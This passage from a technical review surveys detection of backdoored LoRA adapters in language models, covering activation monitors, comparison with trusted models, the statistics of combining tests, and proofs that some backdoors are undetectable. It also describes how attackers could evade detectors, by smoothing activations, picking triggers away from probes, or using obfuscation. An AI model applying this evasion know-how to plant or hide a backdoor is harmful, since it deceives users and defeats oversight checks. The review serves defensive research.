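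Obidov and colleagues report no adaptive test, though they acknowledge that an attacker might train an adapter to produce smoother activations. The backdoor must still change the model's answer, but it doesn't by definition have to cause a spike in the output of A. LoRAScan's score also depends on A, while many pairs of A and B have the same product BA and therefore behave identically. A defender could convert every adapter to one standard pair before calibrating, or could instead monitor the output of B, which depends only on the product. In the published tests, monitoring B's output rejected 92.3% of triggered prompts, with practically the same false alarm rate. Losing six percentage points against ordinary attackers may be worthwhile if it removes an easy way to disguise the signal.

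### Comparing the suspect with a trusted model

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) report the most relevant adaptive test of a method that runs the model. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the public model should learn the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then run both models on other prompts and rank those prompts by how much the activations differ. Prompts close to the trigger should rank near the top, which gives the defender a clue to the trigger.

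The signal is much stronger for the trigger than for prompts that only resemble it. Across eight backdoored models, triggered prompts scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts on one version of the measure, while prompts resembling the trigger scored 0.5 to 33 above. The scores for similar prompts matter more to a defender who has to find the trigger. They were below 1 for two of the eight models, although the method still ranked relevant prompts far better than chance.

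Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's on near misses and ordinary prompts. They conclude that this attacker can't suppress the signal without weakening the hidden behaviour. Defenders want a test that forces this trade-off, and no weight-only adapter detector has comparable evidence. But the result covers one form of attack, the attacker didn't know which prompts the defender would use for training, and most of the suspects were whole models rather than adapters. Repeating the test on adapters should be easier in one respect, because the defender already has the exact base model, but it would still require a separate training run for each suspect.

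A comparison with the base model can also help to partly repair a suspect adapter. The defence from Huo and colleagues measures how far the adapter has turned the model's refusal direction and corrects the activations in the last eight layers while the model runs. On three base models, it reduced the average attack success rate from 74–78% to 39–50%, while accuracy on mathematics problems fell by about two percentage points. A backdoor that works 40% of the time is still dangerous, so the repair isn't a reason to accept an adapter that has failed a test.

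### Flagging on either test or on both

Lelle combined probing with the norm statistic and flagged an adapter if either exceeded its threshold. On the 1.5B model, this caught all 30 poisoned adapters even without RFC phrases. But the norm statistic caught all 30 by itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the combination is better than the norm statistic alone. On the 7B model, the norm statistic added nothing. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 34 adapters, so they aren't independent evidence.

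Combining tests changes the number of false alarms as well. If two tests each flag 2% of benign adapters, independently of one another, flagging on either gives

1 − 0.98² = 3.96%

If two tests each have a 2% false alarm rate and their errors are independent, flagging only the adapters that both tests flag lowers the rate to 0.04%. This matters because backdoored adapters are probably rare. Suppose a repository has 100,000 adapters, 100 of them backdoored. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the true prevalence. A weight test that catches 97% with a 2% false alarm rate flags 97 backdoored adapters and 1,998 benign ones, so only 4.6% of its flags are correct. If 65% of the backdoored adapters evade it, as in two of the attacks on PEFTGuard, it catches 35 and the share falls to 1.7%.

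The next table adds a probing test that catches 25 of every 30 backdoored adapters, as Lelle's did without RFC phrases. It assumes that probing also has a 2% false alarm rate and that the two tests make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Benign flagged | Backdoored caught, no evasion | Flags that are right | Backdoored caught, 65% evade weight test | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
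| Weight test only | 1,998 | 97 | 4.6% | 35 | 1.7% |
| Either test | 3,956 | 99 or 100 | 2.5% | 89 | 2.2% |
| Both tests | 40 | 81 | 67% | 29 | 42% |

Flagging an adapter only if it fails both tests makes the flags far more reliable. It also saves computing time, because the repository has to probe only the adapters that fail the weight test. At 1,200 short answers per adapter and 100 answers a second, probing those 2,095 adapters would take about seven hours, compared with two weeks for all 100,000. But an attacker then has to pass only one test, and can choose the easier one. Flagging adapters that fail either test forces attackers to pass both, but produces nearly 4,000 false alarms.

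The figure of 89 also depends heavily on the two tests being independent. The attacker chooses both the weights and the trigger, so an attacker who evades the weight test can also pick a trigger far from the probes. If probing then flags backdoored adapters no more often than benign ones, the either-test rule catches about 36 instead of 89, and fewer than 1% of the adapters it flags are backdoored. The second test would have doubled the false alarms and caught only one more backdoor. A repository would do better to put part of its effort into a monitor like LoRAScan in the software that runs the adapter, because the attacker eventually has to use the trigger there.

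## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Each experiment so far tests one detector, and that detector's failure doesn't show that another will fail. Some proofs go further and cover every possible test, including tests that nobody has invented yet.

### A limit on every test

The limit depends on the total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, use it in one of the newest proofs. Let P(x) be the share of benign adapters for which a test measures the value x, and Q(x) the share of backdoored ones. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

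d = ½ × (sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all values x)

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For any test,

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ d

Suppose a statistic has three possible values:

| Value | Benign adapters | Backdoored adapters | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| High | 10% | 30% | 20 |

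The differences add up to 60 points, so d is 0.3. A test that flags medium and high values catches 70% of backdoored adapters and flags 40% of benign ones, which reaches the limit. No rule can do better, because this one flags every value that is more common among backdoored adapters.

The same limit applies to the AUROC. At a false positive rate of f, the detection rate is at most f + d, and the area under that line gives

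AUROC ≤ ½ + d − d²/2

With d = 0.3, no test of this statistic can have an AUROC above 0.755.

The limit applies only to what the test measures. If an attacker gives backdoored adapters the same distribution of entropy as benign ones, a test of entropy alone does no better than guessing. Another test may still work, since updates with equal spectra can behave differently. Even if the attacker matches every statistic separately, a test can still flag combinations of values that benign adapters rarely have.

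To defeat every weight-only detector, an attacker has to make d small for the whole file. Computing a statistic from the weights cannot increase the distance, so the limit then applies to every statistic. It also applies to behavioural tests on inputs the defender chooses, because the model's answers are determined by its weights and those inputs. It doesn't apply to a monitor that receives the trigger from the attacker, because the defender couldn't otherwise have had that information.

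### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a slightly weaker sense. The distance between honest and backdoored models may be large, but no efficient test can use it to tell them apart. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Such proofs assume, as modern encryption does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice.

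In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by slightly altering the application. The paper proves two results, for observers with different access to the model.

| | Observer can only query the model | Observer sees all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer of random weights |
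| Assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids, or about faint patterns in noise, are hard |
| Can someone who has seen triggered inputs make new ones? | No | Yes |

In the query-only case, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This would defeat any amount of phrase-guessing like Lelle's. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the mechanism from someone who inspects the weights, so a weight-only method might still detect it.

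The guarantee against observers who see the weights is stronger but covers a much narrower range of models. The attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even given the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept and point out that practical networks usually start from random weights and are then trained further.

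Neither result covers LoRA adapters. The query-only proof applies to "any classifier", but it assumes the attacker can add new parts to the network. A LoRA file can only make a low-rank change to existing matrices, and the proof doesn't show that such a change could do the necessary calculation.

The other result is hard to apply to adapters because it requires a known distribution of honest weights. In the networks it covers, the hidden layer is drawn at random from a standard distribution, so the attacker knows exactly what to imitate. Honest adapters are trained on thousands of different tasks, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of their weights. The attacker therefore can't prove that a backdoored adapter matches that distribution, and the defender can't calculate how far the adapter is from it.

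### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

Because of these results, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognise the trigger when it arrives. They study a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function from an agreed class, such as networks of a certain size.
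2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer from the honest function on the trigger, and may differ from it on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

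The defender sees the complete function, as someone with an adapter file does. The random choice of trigger is essential because, as Christiano and colleagues explain, attackers who could pick the trigger could make the clean and backdoored cases symmetrical, so the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost always if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension, a measure of the class's flexibility, is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. Straight lines that divide a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but no four points in all sixteen.

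The defender wins by relearning the function from its own answers. They collect its answers on a random sample of inputs, small enough that it probably includes none whose answers the attacker changed. They use these answers to predict the answer on the suspect input, repeat this with new samples, and take the majority prediction. If that prediction differs from the function's actual answer, the input is probably the trigger.

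For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof bounds the defender's failure rate at about 1.5%. With an ε of one in 10,000, the same calculation gives no guarantee. As a rough estimate for an adapter, if the VC dimension equals the number of weights in a rank-8 adapter for Llama-2-7B (4.2 million), a 1% failure rate would require the backdoor to affect no more than one prompt in about 6.3 billion. A trigger could easily be that rare, but each vote would take about 1.3 billion prompts.

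The general strategy also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class. For decision trees, which answer by following a path of yes-or-no questions, an even faster defence exists when all inputs are equally likely. A backdoor that affects very few inputs involves an unusually long path, so the defender only has to check the length of the suspect input's path. This resembles LoRAScan, which also looks for unusual internal activity on a single input.

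If certain cryptographic tools exist, there is no efficient defence against backdoors in general computer circuits of moderate size. The main tool is indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. A defender who has both the scrambled program and the trigger can then do barely better than guess.

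Neither the positive nor the negative result applies directly to adapters. The positive result assumes that the attacker doesn't choose the trigger, but someone who publishes a backdoored adapter does. The negative result relies on an obfuscated program, and its proof doesn't show that a low-rank change to a trained language model could contain one.

### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Later work covers more kinds of models. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the query-only result to image classification. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) claims to guarantee undetectability in pre-trained image classifiers, even against observers who see the weights. However, it compares backdoored models with copies that contain added noise, not with honestly trained models.

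Bogdanov and colleagues bound the total variation distance for all of a network's weights, so the bound holds even for detectors with unlimited computing time. Their proof covers networks with many layers if the first layer is a frozen random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, the later layers roughly preserve differences between inputs, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. The distance is then about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 would give a distance of 0.1, so no detector's AUROC could exceed 0.595.

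The attacker gains less from this than from an ordinary backdoor. The secret lets them find pairs of different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, but it doesn't let them choose the network's answer. Honestly trained networks contain such pairs too, and the attacker's advantage is knowing where they are.

The distance bound implies that if d is small, any weakness must be about as common in honest models as in backdoored ones, because whether a model has the weakness depends only on its weights. Suppose every backdoored adapter has a short phrase that makes it answer "HACKED". Unless honest adapters nearly always have such a phrase too, a defender with unlimited time could tell the two kinds apart by trying every short phrase, so the backdoor could at best be hidden from efficient tests.

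LoRA superficially resembles these networks because its thin matrix A also starts out random and compresses its input, for example from 4,096 numbers to 8. But training changes A, the original matrix W₀ still receives the full input, and the activations inside a language model aren't whole numbers.

Two other constructions concern language models. One uses obfuscation to hide a backdoor from observers who see the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical. Even its models without a backdoor must contain obfuscated programs, which would make them very unlike ordinary adapters. The other construction writes cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that no efficient search can find the trigger. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), this doesn't make the weights fully indistinguishable from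 those of a model without a backdoor.

### What training can install

In all of these proofs, the attacker can construct the model deliberately. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can convey the trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned training examples. A training procedure that installs a rule this way must learn it from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover the rule. A rule too hard to learn can't be installed this way.

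Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, retraining all the weights instead of using LoRA. In two of the tests, the inputs were lists of sixteen numbers. The simple rule depended on the number at one secret position, while the hard rule combined all sixteen numbers using secret weights. The table shows accuracy at separating new triggered inputs from ordinary ones after training with 10,000 triggered examples, where guessing would give 50%.

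| Trigger rule | Backdoored model | Defender's copy of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Secret combination of all positions | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |
| Grammatical structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical word pattern | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the models were 82% to 87% accurate on their own training examples but no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. Training therefore won't necessarily find a well-hidden backdoor, even if one exists. The proofs describe particular ways of building a model, and training on poisoned examples ordinarily produces a different kind of model. Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, although they find it more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated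 in a looser sense.

This is only limited reassurance for a repository. The publisher of an adapter can edit its weights directly, which Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover. The defender also needs labelled examples of triggered inputs, which are hard to get before an attack. An adapter with an easily learned trigger rule could still pass a weight-only detector, because recovering the rule is a different task from detecting a backdoor.

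### What a detector's record shows

Z-PEFT's AUROC of 0.9986, taken at face value, implies that the distance d is at least 0.95 for the benign and backdoored adapters in its test collection, so those backdoors are detectable. This doesn't contradict the proofs, which concern other models. To refute the undetectability result for observers who see the weights, a detector would have to recognise backdoors built by Goldwasser and colleagues' method, which would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable.

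*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli et al., 2024) proves a compatible result using statistics: no detector can work universally without assumptions about the adversary, except when the data can take very few values. The paper adds that detectors can still succeed in specific scenarios, as published ones have.

Successful evasion doesn't prove that a backdoor is undetectable. In one of Sun and colleagues' settings, all the altered adapters passed PEFTGuard, but the distance between their weights and those of benign adapters could be close to 1. Another detector might easily distinguish the two groups, just as entrants in the 2022 competition found backdoors in the weights of networks that had fooled MNTD.
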